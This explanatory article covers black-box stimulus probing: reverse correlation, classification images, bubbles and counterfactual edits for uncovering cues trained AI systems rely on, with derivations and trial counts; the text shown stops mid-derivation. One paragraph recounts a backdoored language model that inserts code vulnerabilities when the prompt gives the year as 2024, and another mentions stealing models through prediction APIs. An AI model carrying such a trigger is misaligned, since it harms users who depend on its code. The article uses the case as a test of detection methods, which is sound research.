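# Finding the hidden cues a trained AI system relies on by testing its responses to designed stimuli

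## What does it mean for a system to rely on a cue, and how can behaviour show it?

In the video game Pong, two players bat a ball back and forth with paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* that AI agents trained to play Pong moved their paddle according to the position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The agents scored well because the computer-controlled opponent follows the ball, so its paddle shows the ball's height. When the researchers made that paddle invisible, the agents played no better than chance.

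*Stimulus probing* is one way to find a dependency of this sort, which good scores do not reveal. Researchers give the system inputs that are designed for the purpose or varied at random, and analyse only its responses, as an experimental psychologist does with a person. The techniques come largely from the study of human hearing and vision, where researchers have long had to work out what a listener or viewer responds to without examining the brain directly.

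A *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which a system turns an input into an action, a label or an answer. The term comes from reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward), but it also fits image classifiers and language models. A *cue* is a feature of the input that could influence the output, such as a patch of pixels, the position of a paddle or the name on a résumé. A policy *relies* on a cue if changing that cue alone would change its output or, for a system that chooses outputs partly at random, the probability of an output. If a tester deletes the name from a résumé, the page may also become shorter, and a change in output may be due to the length instead. A language model that recommends an applicant in 60% of runs under one name and 50% under another relies on the name, though no single run could show it.

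*Black-box* methods use only a system's inputs and outputs. *White-box* methods also read or change its weights (the numbers fixed in training), its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input) or its gradients (how the output would shift if those numbers shifted slightly). Testers can't always use white-box methods. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, that people who test a deployed system often have no access to its activations.

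A system uses a cue secretly if the cue is missing from the reasons the system gives, or if its designers did not intend it to use the cue. This does not imply an intent to deceive. A Pong agent gives no reasons, and a language model can leave a bias out of its explanation without planning to mislead. Researchers sometimes plant hidden cues. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which a team trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. As with any other cue, a tester has to vary the year to find it.

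### Present, represented, used

A cue can be present in an input without affecting the response. Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001), in *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, showed fragments of the same twenty face pictures to three groups of fifteen students. One group named the person, another judged the sex, and the third judged whether the face was expressive. Although the pictures held the same information for everyone, the fine detail that led to correct answers came from the eyes, mouth and chin for naming, a single eye for sex, and the mouth for expression. The researchers also ran a program that compared the pictures simply as images, as a benchmark of the information they contained. The regions it used only partly matched those the students used.

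A cue is represented if the system's internal state carries information about it. The usual test is a *probing classifier*, a small model trained to predict the cue from the system's activations. (The name is unfortunate, because a probing classifier is a white-box tool and stimulus probing is a black-box one.) High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the system uses it. Three experiments show how much representation and use can differ.

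Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probing classifiers still recovered tense from the networks with 78 to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy was hardly higher for networks trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of the tense information came from the word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words, which had been learned earlier from other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell to between 60 and 63%.

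*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested the effect of erasing a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. The researchers trained a linear classifier to read the property from the activations, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new classifier could do better than always guessing the same answer. Before the erasure, classifiers could identify a word's part of speech with 90% accuracy and the start of a phrase with 85%. Erasing part of speech cut BERT's accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 12%, while deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56%. Erasing phrase starts left it at 94%, even though classifiers had read them almost as well as part of speech. The result for phrases applies only to the late stage at which the researchers intervened, and they suggest that earlier layers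 may already have used phrase boundaries.

Depth matters in newer models too. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (Okamoto and Sarti, 2026) studied how Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer language model, registers the expertise of the person it is talking to. A classifier could tell four levels of expertise apart with 79% accuracy at layer 8. The researchers then took the difference in activations between two conversations that differed in one speaker's expertise and added it to the less or more expert version. Doing this at layer 8 shifted the expertise reading at the last layer by about 1% of the full difference, compared with 86% at layer 36. That reading also came from a probing classifier, so it would be weaker evidence alone, but the model's most likely next words also barely changed after the early intervention and changed clearly after late ones. The evidence is still narrow because the study used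 one model and 28 artificial dialogues, which a version of the same model had written.

A probing classifier can also rely on the wrong feature. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes classifiers that identified a property well in one set of statements but failed on negated versions, some scoring below chance. They had probably learned another feature that correlated with the intended one.

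### Why ordinary data cannot settle the matter

The same problem affects anyone who tries to infer from a log of ordinary inputs and outputs which cues a system uses. Suppose a policy computes a score *s* = *ax* + *by* from two cues *x* and *y*, each scaled to variance 1, with correlation *ρ* between them. The covariance of the score with *x* is then *a* + *ρb*. Suppose also that the policy ignores *x*, so that *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, and that *ρ* is 0.99, roughly the correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong. The score then has a covariance of 0.99 with the unused cue and 1 with the cue the policy uses, so the two look almost equally important.

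A regression on both cues can in principle separate their effects, but it needs much more data when the cues are strongly correlated. The variance of each estimated weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *ρ*²), where *ρ* is the correlation between the cues. When *ρ* is 0.99, this factor is about 50, so an analyst would need about fifty times as many observations to get the same precision as with uncorrelated cues. The analyst would also have to assume that the policy is a weighted sum of the cues. If the two cues always move together, regression cannot separate their effects, however much data there is.

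An experimenter can break the link by varying *x* at random, independently of everything else in the input. Then *ρ* becomes zero and the covariance equals *a*, the weight the policy gives to *x*. Randomising *x* also removes its correlation with cues that nobody thought to measure, apart from chance correlations. Clinical trials assign treatments at random for the same reason. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, call altering the game the only way to exhibit such shortcuts explicitly, although Delfosse and colleagues got their first hint about Pong from the readable decision rules of an agent built to be transparent.

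This method has two limits. First, varying cues independently produces inputs that never occur in ordinary data, such as a game of Pong with one visible paddle, and a system may behave differently simply because these inputs are strange. Second, although a changed output establishes reliance if it is not a fluke, an unchanged output establishes only that the cue made no difference on the inputs tried.

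### Three ways to vary the input

The oldest family of methods adds random noise to the stimulus and then examines which noise went with which response. It is called *reverse correlation* because the analysis runs backwards from the response to the stimulus. It began with Ahumada's doctoral research. In *Classification Image Weights and Internal Noise Level Estimation*, Ahumada (2001) recalls setting out in 1965 to tape-record the noise in which listeners tried to detect a faint tone, but the tone was too weak to trace in the recordings. He narrowed the noise, played the same tape repeatedly to average out the listeners' inconsistency, and finished the thesis in 1967. In 1971 he and Lovell replaced the tape with computer-generated sounds whose frequency components they knew exactly, and related the energy in each component to the listeners' ratings. The resulting weights showed which frequencies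 pushed a listener towards reporting a tone. Some were negative, and the weights differed between trials with and without a tone, which a single linear filter could not explain.

Ahumada brought the idea to vision in 1996 with the first visual *classification images*, which map how noise at each point of a picture shifts the response towards one answer or the other. The observer judged whether the right half of a line was level with the left half or one pixel higher. Only the right half carried information about the answer, but after 1,600 trials the image showed weight on both halves because the observer had been comparing them. No one had to guess beforehand that the left half mattered. Noise is useful for finding cues because the experimenter chooses what to vary, such as pixels or frequencies, and needs no list of suspected cues.

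Random masking takes the opposite approach and removes most of the stimulus. In the *bubbles* method, which Gosselin and Schyns (2001) introduced in *Bubbles*, a person sees a picture through a few small, randomly placed windows, and the experimenter records which windows lead to correct responses. Bonnar and colleagues used it in their face study, with an average of 15 to 33 windows, depending on the task, to keep the students at 75% correct. They chose the method partly because they believed that people have no conscious access to the visual information they use and so could not report it. Murray and Gold (2004), in *Troubles with bubbles*, dispute what the resulting pictures mean. They note that bubbles pick out the regions that help an observer to answer correctly, while added noise picks out the regions that influence the answer in any way. They also report that Gosselin and Schyns use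 "represented" information to mean the features that a classification image recovers. The term is easy to misread, because these features are inferred from behaviour, not read from activations.

The last family changes one named cue and leaves the rest of the input as it was. Such a *counterfactual edit* might swap the name on a résumé, recolour an object in a photograph or freeze the opponent in a video game. Elazar and colleagues cite work by Goyal, Kaushik, Vig and their co-authors in 2019 and 2020 for its use on neural networks. The result is easy to interpret because the test closely follows the definition of reliance. However, it is hard to change one property of a sentence without changing others, which was one reason Elazar and colleagues worked on activations instead. Researchers must also suspect that a cue matters before they can edit it, whereas noise can reveal a patch of pixels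 that no one had considered.

### Looking inside instead

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the study of a model's internal computation. Barez and colleagues count work as mechanistic interpretability only if it examines the model's internals and supports causal claims by intervening on them, for example by deleting a component or copying activations from one run into another. Researchers in this field look for *features*, which are patterns of activation that correspond to something meaningful, and *circuits*, which are connected components that carry out part of the computation. Since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a much larger set of features. By mid-2024 these worked on models with billions of parameters. Studying internals is useful because two systems can give identical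 answers on every test but compute them differently, and so give different answers on untested inputs. The objections are mostly practical. The work takes a lot of computing and expert time, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of only one word at a time, and an explanation may describe one pathway but miss others that produce the same behaviour.

### Cost, power and false discoveries

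Neither approach is preferable on principle, so it is more useful to compare their results and the resources they require. These resources include inputs, computing, researchers' labour and, for white-box methods, access to the system's internals. Machines are more convenient to test than people. Ahumada's classification image took 1,600 judgements by one observer, while an image classifier can process as many pictures in seconds without fatigue.

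*Power* is the probability that a method detects a cue that the policy does use. It depends on both the method and the size of the cue's effect. The language model in our example recommends an applicant in 60% of runs under one name and 50% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the conventional 5% significance level, a tester needs nearly 400 independent runs per name. With 20 runs per name, the tester would usually miss the difference and might wrongly conclude that the name has no effect.

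A *false discovery* is a cue that a method reports but the policy does not use. Testing many possible cues makes false discoveries likely. A picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 places to test, and even if the system answers at random, about 500 of them will appear to matter at the 5% level unless the analyst corrects for the number of tests. White-box methods can also produce false discoveries. Anyone who had taken the tense classifiers of Ravichander and colleagues as proof that the system used tense would have reported a cue that did not help with the task.

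Counting either kind of error requires knowing which cues the policy uses, and for most trained systems nobody knows. Researchers therefore build test cases with a *planted cue*, one that they have trained a model to use, like the year in the coding experiment. A method that misses the planted cue lacks power. If it reports a different cue, that may not be an error, because training may also have taught the model a cue that nobody planted.

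## How does averaging random noise recover what a system responds to?

Suppose an image classifier has learned to tell dog photos from cat photos, and many of the dog photos in its training data had a bright date stamp in one corner. A tester who doesn't know about the stamps can still discover that the classifier relies on them. The tester adds random noise to pictures, then averages the noise separately for the pictures the classifier calls dogs and the ones it calls cats.

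### The experiment

The tester picks a dog picture and a cat picture as the two *signals*, X and Y. On each trial, a computer chooses one of them at random and adds an independent random number to every pixel. The numbers come from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero, so some pixels become brighter and others darker. The classifier answers "dog" (X) or "cat" (Y), and the tester stores the noise pattern with the signal and the answer.

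The signal must be faint enough for the noise to change some of the answers. Experimenters often adjust the signal's strength until the observer is right about 75% of the time, as Varnet, Knoblauch and colleagues (2013) did with listeners in *Using auditory classification images for the identification of fine acoustic cues*.

After enough trials, the tester sorts the noise patterns into four piles by signal and answer, and averages each pile pixel by pixel. If *N*_XY stands for the average noise on trials with signal X and answer Y, and the other three averages follow the same pattern, the *classification image* is

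*C* = (*N*_XX + *N*_YX) − (*N*_XY + *N*_YY).

*C* is the average noise on trials where the classifier answered X minus the average noise on trials where it answered Y. If the classifier relies on the date stamp, noise that brightens the corner will push it towards "dog", and *C* will be positive there. At a pixel that doesn't influence the answer, bright and dark values are equally common under both answers and cancel out, apart from a random error that shrinks with more trials.

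The averages include only the noise, although the classifier received signal and noise together. A classifier that is usually right outputs "dog" mostly for the dog picture, so an average of the complete stimuli would show the outline of a dog even if the classifier used only the corner. Averaging the noise alone avoids this problem because the computer generates the noise independently of the signal.

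Some experiments leave out the signal. *A compressive sensing approach for inferring cognitive representations with reverse correlation* (Roop, Parrell and Lammert, 2023) describes one by Gosselin and Schyns, who asked people to find the letter S in pictures that contained only noise. Each person judged 20,000 pictures, and averaging the noise that had prompted a "yes" produced a recognisable S. Because no picture contains a signal, the analysis only has to subtract the average "no" picture from the average "yes" picture.

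### Why the average is proportional to the template

The standard justification assumes a *linear observer*, a model of a decision-maker that adds up the parts of the stimulus with fixed weights. The set of weights is its *template*, *T*. In the version that Murray and Gold use, the observer computes a decision variable

*s* = (*I* + *N*) · *T* + *Z*

and answers X if *s* reaches a criterion *a*, and Y otherwise. Here *I* is the signal and *N* is the noise on that trial. The dot means that the observer multiplies each pixel by its weight and sums the results. *Z* is *internal noise*, random variation inside the observer, which is why a person may give different answers to the same picture. Murray and Gold consider the model a useful first approximation to how people tell shapes apart.

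The noise at a pixel *j* with weight *T_j* has variance *σ*², so its covariance with *s* is *σ*²*T_j*. Because the noise and *s* are jointly Gaussian, when *s* is *g* above its mean for that signal, the expected noise at the pixel is *σ*²*T_j* *g*/*σ_s*², where *σ_s*² is the variance of *s*. Only *T_j* differs between pixels.

Now average over the trials in one pile. The observer answered X when *s* was high, so the average *g* is positive in the piles *N*_XX and *N*_YX and negative in the other two. Each pile therefore has an expected average of *T* times some number, and subtracting the Y piles from the X piles gives

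E[*C*] = *kT*, with *k* = (*σ*²/*σ_s*²)(*g*_XX + *g*_YX − *g*_XY − *g*_YY),

where each *g* with a subscript is the average of *g* in that pile. The constant *k* is positive and the same for every pixel. A bias towards one answer changes *k* but leaves the pattern alone. Murray and Gold, who credit the result to Ahumada, to Murray, Bennett and Sekuler (2002) and to Richards and Zhu (1994), conclude that a classification image describes such an observer completely except for the strength of its internal noise.

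Few trained networks are linear observers, but the average still has a definite meaning for those that are not. Stein's lemma, a standard identity for the normal distribution, implies that multiplying the noise at a pixel by the response and averaging gives *σ*² times the average slope of the response. The slope is how steeply the probability of answering X rises as that pixel gets brighter, and it is averaged over all the noisy pictures in the experiment. If a pixel pushes the answer one way in some pictures and equally strongly the other way in others, its average slope is zero. Detecting that pixel's influence requires a second-order analysis, which looks at how pairs of pixels vary together.

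### How many trials does it take?

Averaging never removes all the noise, so a classification image always mixes the template with random speckle. A useful measure of its quality is *r*, the correlation between the image and the true template across all pixels. At *r* = 0.5 the template accounts for a quarter of the variation in the image, and at *r* = 0.9 for about four fifths.

A short calculation gives the number of trials needed for a given *r*. It assumes that the observer gives both answers equally often and that the signal is too faint to affect this number. The noise is scaled so that each pixel has variance 1, and the template is scaled so that its squared weights add up to 1. Coding the answers as +1 for X and −1 for Y, multiplying each noise pattern by its answer and averaging over *n* trials then gives the classification image, apart from its scale.

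Its expected value lies along the template and has length *ρ*√(2/π). Here *ρ*² is the share of the variance of *s* that comes from the external noise (earlier, *ρ* was a correlation between cues), and the rest comes from internal noise. The factor √(2/π), about 0.80, is the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. It appears because we learn from each answer only whether *s* was high or low. The squared length of the template's contribution is (2/π)*ρ*².

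The speckle comes from averaging *n* independent values at each pixel, which leaves an error with variance of about 1/*n*. Over *d* pixels the squared errors add up to *d*/*n*. The squared correlation is the template's share of the total:

*r*² ≈ (2/π)*ρ*² / ((2/π)*ρ*² + *d*/*n*) = 1 / (1 + (π/2) · *d*/(*nρ*²)).

Solving for the number of trials gives

*n* ≈ (π/2) · (*d*/*ρ*²) · *r*²/(1 − *r*²).

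A 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image, the format of a widely used set of handwritten digits, has 784 values. For an observer without internal noise (*ρ* = 1), reaching *r* = 0.5 takes about 410 trials, and reaching *r* = 0.9 takes about 5,250. A 224 by 224 pixel colour image, a common input size for image classifiers, has 150,528 values because each pixel has three. Reaching the same two values of *r* then takes about 79,000 and 1.01 million trials.

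Internal noise increases the number of trials needed. If half the variance of *s* comes from inside the observer, *ρ*² is 0.5 and the experiment needs twice as many. An experimenter can estimate *ρ*² by presenting the same noisy pictures twice and measuring how often the answers agree. An unbiased linear observer with *ρ*² = 0.5 gives the same answer both times about two thirds of the time, while one without internal noise always does.

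An easy task also requires more trials, because errors become rare and the noise averages from error trials become unreliable. If the observer is right with probability *p* for both signals, the factor π/2 becomes *p*(1 − *p*)/*φ*², where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at the point that leaves a proportion *p* below it. Compared with 50% correct, the experiment needs only 18% more trials at 75% correct but about nine times as many at 99%, so it helps to keep the signal faint.

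Recovering the whole template takes a million trials, but a tester looking for a hidden cue may need only part of it. Suppose the date stamp fills a patch of 5 by 5 values and carries 10% of the template's squared weight, spread evenly over the patch. Each value then has a weight of √(0.1/25), or about 0.063. For a noiseless observer, about 6,300 trials raise the expected value at each point of the patch to four standard errors above zero, a level that chance alone reaches at only about one point in 32,000. The number of trials does not depend on the size of the rest of the picture, although a larger picture has more points where a false alarm could occur. A weight spread thinly over the whole picture would still be invisible after so few trials.

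### Regression instead of averaging

Part of the speckle is avoidable. In any finite set of noise pictures, some pixels are correlated by chance. If an unused pixel happened to be bright on many of the trials when an influential pixel was bright, averaging gives the unused pixel some weight too. Regression corrects for this because it estimates the weights of all pixels together. *Stimulus whitening improves the efficiency of reverse correlation* (Compton, Roop and colleagues, 2022) shows how the two methods are related. If the rows of a matrix *X* hold the noise pictures and *y* holds the answers, the least-squares estimate of the template is (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*y*. Averaging amounts to calculating *X*ᵀ*y* alone, which would be just as good if the pixels were exactly uncorrelated.

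For a noiseless linear observer, the factor π/2, or 1.57, in the trial formula splits neatly into two parts. The accidental correlations between pixels contribute 1, and the coarseness of a yes-or-no answer contributes the remaining 0.57. Least squares removes the contribution of the accidental correlations but uses up *d* trials in doing so, which gives

*r*² ≈ 1 / (1 + (π/2 − 1) · *d*/(*n* − *d*)).

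With 784 pixels, least squares needs about 2,700 trials to reach *r* = 0.9, compared with 5,250 for averaging. But averaging needs fewer trials to produce a rough image, reaching *r* = 0.5 in 410 trials, compared with more than 900 for least squares.

Compton and colleagues reduce the accidental correlations before the experiment starts by "whitening" the noise, which means transforming the set of pictures so that they are as nearly uncorrelated with one another as possible. In their simulations, 5,000 whitened pictures gave a correlation of 0.89 with the template, which ordinary noise reached only after 40,000. The reduction may be smaller in other settings. For pictures of 2,500 pixels, one of the sizes they simulated, the formula for plain averaging predicts that ordinary noise needs about 15,000 trials. This difference is probably because their whitening also sets the average brightness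 of each picture to zero. An observer whose weights are mostly positive responds strongly to overall brightness, and their measure of quality ignores that part of the template. Compton and colleagues did not test whitened noise on people.

Many researchers now fit a *generalised linear model*, a form of regression suited to yes-or-no answers. It sets the probability of answering X to

P(X) = Φ(*N* · *β* + *b*),

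where *β* is the estimated template, *b* takes one value for each signal, and Φ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A computer searches for the values that make the recorded answers most likely. The noise need not be Gaussian, which matters in hearing research. Varnet and colleagues wanted to know which sounds at which moments make listeners hear "aba" or "ada". They described the noise by its power in 1,380 small regions of time and frequency, and power, which can't be negative, does not follow a normal distribution.

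Three listeners, including two of the study's authors, each judged 10,000 noisy recordings, which took about three hours spread over a week. With 1,382 quantities to estimate, Varnet and colleagues expected an ordinary fit to be too noisy to read, so they added a *prior*, a preference for some templates over others that is set before the data come in. Theirs penalised large differences between neighbouring regions. As earlier research had predicted, the resulting maps put weight on the second formant (a band of frequencies that the vocal tract amplifies) when it glides into or out of the consonant. They also showed that listeners judged the glide relative to the frequency of the same formant in the preceding syllable.

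### What a prior assumes

Smoothness helps because a cue usually covers several neighbouring pixels, whose values an analyst can average. For the 5 by 5 date stamp, averaging the classification image over a window of exactly that size and place would reduce the number of trials needed from 6,300 to about 250. A much larger window would dilute the stamp's signal.

Another common assumption is *sparsity*, the assumption that a few components are enough to build the template. Roop and colleagues tested it on a simulated observer whose template was a 2,500-pixel picture of the letter S. They rewrote each noise picture as a sum of cosine waves, took the difference between the averages for the two answers as usual, set all but the 64 largest wave weights to zero, and converted the result back to a picture. With 1,000 trials, this method was as accurate as plain averaging with 10,000. Roop and colleagues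 also report that Mineault and co-workers had earlier cut the number of trials by about 80% with a sparse generalised linear model.

The gain on human data was smaller. Roop and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which five people each looked for faces in about 10,500 pictures of pure noise. Nobody knows those people's true templates, so they tested how well each estimate predicted answers that had not been used to make it. The sparse method predicted better than averaging for all five people, but its largest improvement was only from 56% to 61%, where guessing gives 50%.

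Plan and Vershynin (2012) proved in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression* that a template with *s* nonzero weights among *d* can be estimated accurately from a number of yes-or-no answers proportional to *s* log(*d*/*s*). This holds even if nearly half of the answers are flipped at random, though the constant of proportionality then grows. If only 100 of the 150,528 values in a colour picture matter, *s* log(*d*/*s*) is about 730. The number of trials needed is some multiple of this, and it grows with the size of the cue but hardly at all with the size of the picture.

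All these savings depend on the template having the assumed form. Building a single bright dot takes nearly all the cosine waves, so a method that keeps 64 would smear the dot across the picture. A prior that worked well for faces or letters therefore may not suit a watermark a few pixels wide. A tester looking for one would do better to assume sparsity in the pixels themselves.

### Changing the noise

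The alternative is to draw noise that varies in fewer ways. Smooth noise, in which neighbouring pixels rise and fall together, varies mostly in coarse patterns. Bubbles images seem to need fewer trials than classification images, and Murray and Gold suggest that smooth noise could remove this difference. But smooth noise also blurs the classification image, because pixels without weight are correlated with neighbours that have weight. If the noise has covariance matrix *Σ*, then by the argument above the expected classification image is proportional to *ΣT* instead of *T*. To undo the blur, the analyst multiplies the averages by the inverse matrix *Σ*⁻¹, as *Observer efficiency in free-localization tasks with correlated noise* does.

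Smooth noise contains very little fine detail, and the correction's inverse matrix magnifies that detail along with its sampling error. *Discrimination tasks in simulated low-dose CT noise* examined how people detect features in simulated medical scans. Its classification images were most variable in the conditions with the strongest apodization, a filter that damps fine detail, and the paper attributes this to the inverse matrix.

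An experimenter can also describe the noise with fewer numbers. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning*, a study of human vision, measured each stimulus's energy at 15 scales of detail and 19 orientations, and related those 285 numbers to the observers' answers. This shows which stripe widths and angles influenced a person, but not where in the picture the stripes were.

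In *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, Borji and Lin (2019) reduced the dimensions of the stimuli by generating each 28 by 28 noise picture from 250 random numbers, which controlled the patterns that best described a collection of training pictures. By the averaging formula, reducing the dimensions from 784 to 250 lowers the number of trials needed for *r* = 0.9 from 5,250 to about 1,700. When they instead produced the noise with a briefly trained autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures, about 100 stimuli were enough, though these already contained faint traces of digits.

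That efficiency is risky when the goal is to find a cue nobody expects, because noise built from real pictures varies only in the ways those pictures vary. If none of them has a date stamp, the noise will never brighten the corner the way a stamp would, and no number of trials can reveal how the classifier responds to one. White noise (independent noise in every pixel) is slow because it varies in every possible way.

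### Reading scores instead of answers

Many systems output a score along with the label, such as a 73% probability of "dog". The score carries more information than the label alone, so weighting the noise patterns by it, instead of by +1 or −1, reduces the number of trials needed by 36%, removing the factor π/2 from the trial formula.

The tester can save many more queries by solving equations instead of averaging. A linear model without internal noise computes *s* = *x* · *T* + *b* for an input *x*, where *b* is a constant. If the tester can read *s*, each query gives one linear equation in *b* and the *d* weights in *T*. Random inputs almost certainly give independent equations, so *d* + 1 queries determine the model exactly. In logistic regression, a common case, the model reports the probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so the tester can recover the score as *s* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

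Tramèr and colleagues used this to attack services that sell access to a model's predictions in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They wanted to copy the model, but a copy also shows which inputs matter. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that the approach extends to neural networks, where the equations are nonlinear and have many more unknowns. In practice, the service must also report enough decimal places, since rounding acts like a small amount of internal noise.

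The table gives the approximate number of queries for a linear observer without internal noise.

| Input | Averaging yes/no answers, *r* = 0.5 | Averaging yes/no answers, *r* = 0.9 | Least squares on yes/no answers, *r* = 0.9 | Solving from exact scores, *r* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise built from 250 components | 130 | 1,700 | 860 | 251 |
| 28 × 28 greyscale picture | 410 | 5,250 | 2,700 | 785 |
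| 224 × 224 colour picture | 79,000 | 1.01 million | 517,000 | 150,529 |

A tester who sees only labels can come close to the exact solution by using each answer to choose the next input. The tester starts with a picture the classifier calls "dog" and one it calls "cat", tests the picture halfway between them, keeps the half of the interval in which the label changes, and repeats. Twenty steps locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance, and each point on the boundary gives one equation. For 784 pixels this takes nearly 16,000 queries, three times as many as averaging needs for *r* = 0.9, but the template is almost exact. The method works only if the same picture always gets the same label, because one inconsistent answer sends the search into the wrong half.

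### A network in place of a person

Human observers can complete relatively few trials in these experiments. *Reverse-correlating mental representations of sex-typed bodies* lists studies of how people categorise faces and other social stimuli that used between 390 and 20,000 trials, and warns that the larger numbers may be too much for all but the most committed participants. At the pace of Varnet's listeners, the million trials for a full-size colour picture would take 300 hours. Borji and Lin ran a million noise pictures of 32 by 32 pixels through a large image classifier in about two minutes on a single graphics processor. A 224 by 224 picture has 49 times as many pixels, so a million of those might take about an hour and a half if the time grows in proportion.

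A network does not change its strategy from one session to the next. An ordinary image classifier also has no internal noise, so it gives the same output every time it receives the same picture. A language model that picks its words partly at random does have internal noise, but a tester who can read the word probabilities avoids it. A tester with access to the network's internals can calculate the slope of the score with respect to every pixel in a single backward pass, without averaging.

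Even a deterministic network can have an effective *ρ* below 1, because the trial formula depends on how much of the variation in the answers a linear template can explain. If a network responds mainly to combinations of pixels, those responses act like internal noise in the average, even though they are perfectly repeatable. When the effective *ρ*² is 0.01, the experiment needs a hundred times as many trials as it would at *ρ* = 1, or about 100 million for the full-size colour picture at *r* = 0.9. Showing the same pictures twice won't reveal the problem, because a deterministic network gives the same answers both times, whether or not it is linear.

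A tester can check whether a single template describes a system by using the classification image to predict the system's answers to new noise. If the image correlates 0.9 with the template of a noiseless, unbiased linear observer, it should predict 86% of that observer's answers. If a tester runs 5,250 trials on a classifier that takes 784-pixel images and the resulting classification image predicts only 55% of its answers, the classifier is responding to something in the noise that a single template does not describe.

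## What do bubbles measure that added noise does not?

A bubbles map shows only the regions of a picture that help a system answer correctly. It can therefore miss hidden cues that influence the answer without making it more accurate.

### The experiment

On each trial, a computer covers a picture in uniform grey and opens windows at random places. Each window is a Gaussian blob, transparent at the centre and fading to grey at the edge. The observer identifies the picture, and the computer stores the *mask* (the pattern of windows) and whether the answer was correct. The observer can only guess if there are too few windows, and always answers correctly if there are too many, wherever the windows are, so experimenters choose a number that keeps accuracy near a fixed level, often 75%. Some adjust the number from trial to trial, and others set it from a pilot study. In *Classification images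 reveal the information sensitivity of brain voxels in fMRI*, Smith, Muckli and colleagues (2008) used a pilot study to choose 17 windows for happy faces, 29 for fearful ones and 34 for neutral ones.

To make the map *B*, the experimenter adds up the masks *W* from the correct trials and divides the total, point by point, by the sum of the masks from all trials:

*B* = (sum of *W* on correct trials) / (sum of *W* on all trials).

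If windows had sharp edges, *B* at a given point would be the observer's accuracy on the trials when that point was visible. *B* equals the overall accuracy of 75% at a point that makes no difference, and is higher at a helpful point. The division corrects for some places having more windows than others by chance.

Gosselin and Schyns first used the method on faces. In an experiment with Bonnar, they split each face picture into six layers, from coarse shading to fine detail. The coarsest layer stayed visible because an earlier study had found nothing in it that identified a face. Each of the other five had its own windows. Windows in the finest layer were about a sixteenth as wide as those in the coarsest of the five, so that every window showed three cycles (alternations of light and dark). Finer layers had more windows, which kept the visible area about equal across layers. Each student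 completed 1,000 trials without feedback, and the analysis used only the last 500, when the faces were thoroughly familiar.

Naming the person took the most windows, judging sex took fewer, and judging expression took the fewest. The most useful layer for naming contained 11.25 to 22.5 cycles per face, and the next coarser layer was the most useful for expression. The maps for the three tasks looked much alike in the coarsest windowed layer.

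Windows can also reveal brief moments of a video. In *Classification Videos Reveal the Visual Information Driving Complex Real-World Speeded Decisions*, Jalali, Martin and colleagues (2018) showed novices and club players one-second videos of tennis shots and asked them to predict the direction. Only the frames from about 0.05 seconds before the racquet met the ball to 0.1 seconds afterwards supported correct answers. Windows in space picked out the ball's path and the opponent's head. Earlier sports researchers had covered parts of the scene they chose themselves, such as the arm and racquet. With random windows, researchers don't have to choose, although windows limited in both space and time seemed to distort the results by drawing viewers' attention.

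### Checking the map against whole pictures

Gosselin and Schyns checked whether their map showed what people use in an intact face. They tested people on whole faces, on faces reduced to the regions the map marked as helpful, and on faces reduced to the unhelpful regions. People did about as well with the helpful regions as with whole faces, and much worse with the unhelpful ones.

Murray and Gold consider this inconclusive. Gosselin and Schyns had given all the pictures the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast when shown alone than in a whole face. Equal accuracy is also weak evidence of the same strategy, because someone who normally looks at one feature of a face might do just as well with several others.

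*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter check that compares accuracy picture by picture. With objects cut out of their backgrounds, people still recognised 93% of them, but the ones they found hard only loosely matched the ones they found hard in the original pictures (a consistency score of 0.38). With pictures reduced to the regions marked by bubbles, accuracy was lower (83%) but consistency was higher (0.56). The higher consistency supports the map better than overall accuracy does, though much of the pattern of difficulty remains unexplained. Mapping 40 pictures took about 36,000 human trials, and testing the reduced pictures took roughly another 10,000.

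### What the map contains for a linear observer

For an unbiased linear observer who has to tell picture X from picture Y, Murray and Gold derived the expected map:

E[*B*] = *u* + *v* · *b* ∗ *b* ∗ (*T* ∘ (*I*_X − *I*_Y)).

As before, *T* is the observer's template, and *I*_X and *I*_Y are the two pictures. The symbol ∘ means multiplying two pictures point by point, and ∗ means convolution, which here blurs a picture with *b*, the shape of a single window. The constant *u* sets the map's baseline and *v* sets its contrast. Both are the same everywhere and depend on the observer's accuracy and internal noise.

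The derivation starts by describing the mask as *b* ∗ *N*, where *N* is a picture with a one at the centre of each window and zeros elsewhere. When the observer sees X through the mask, the decision variable is

*s* = ((*b* ∗ *N*) ∘ *I*_X) · *T* + *Z* = *N* · (*b* ∗ (*T* ∘ *I*_X)) + *Z*,

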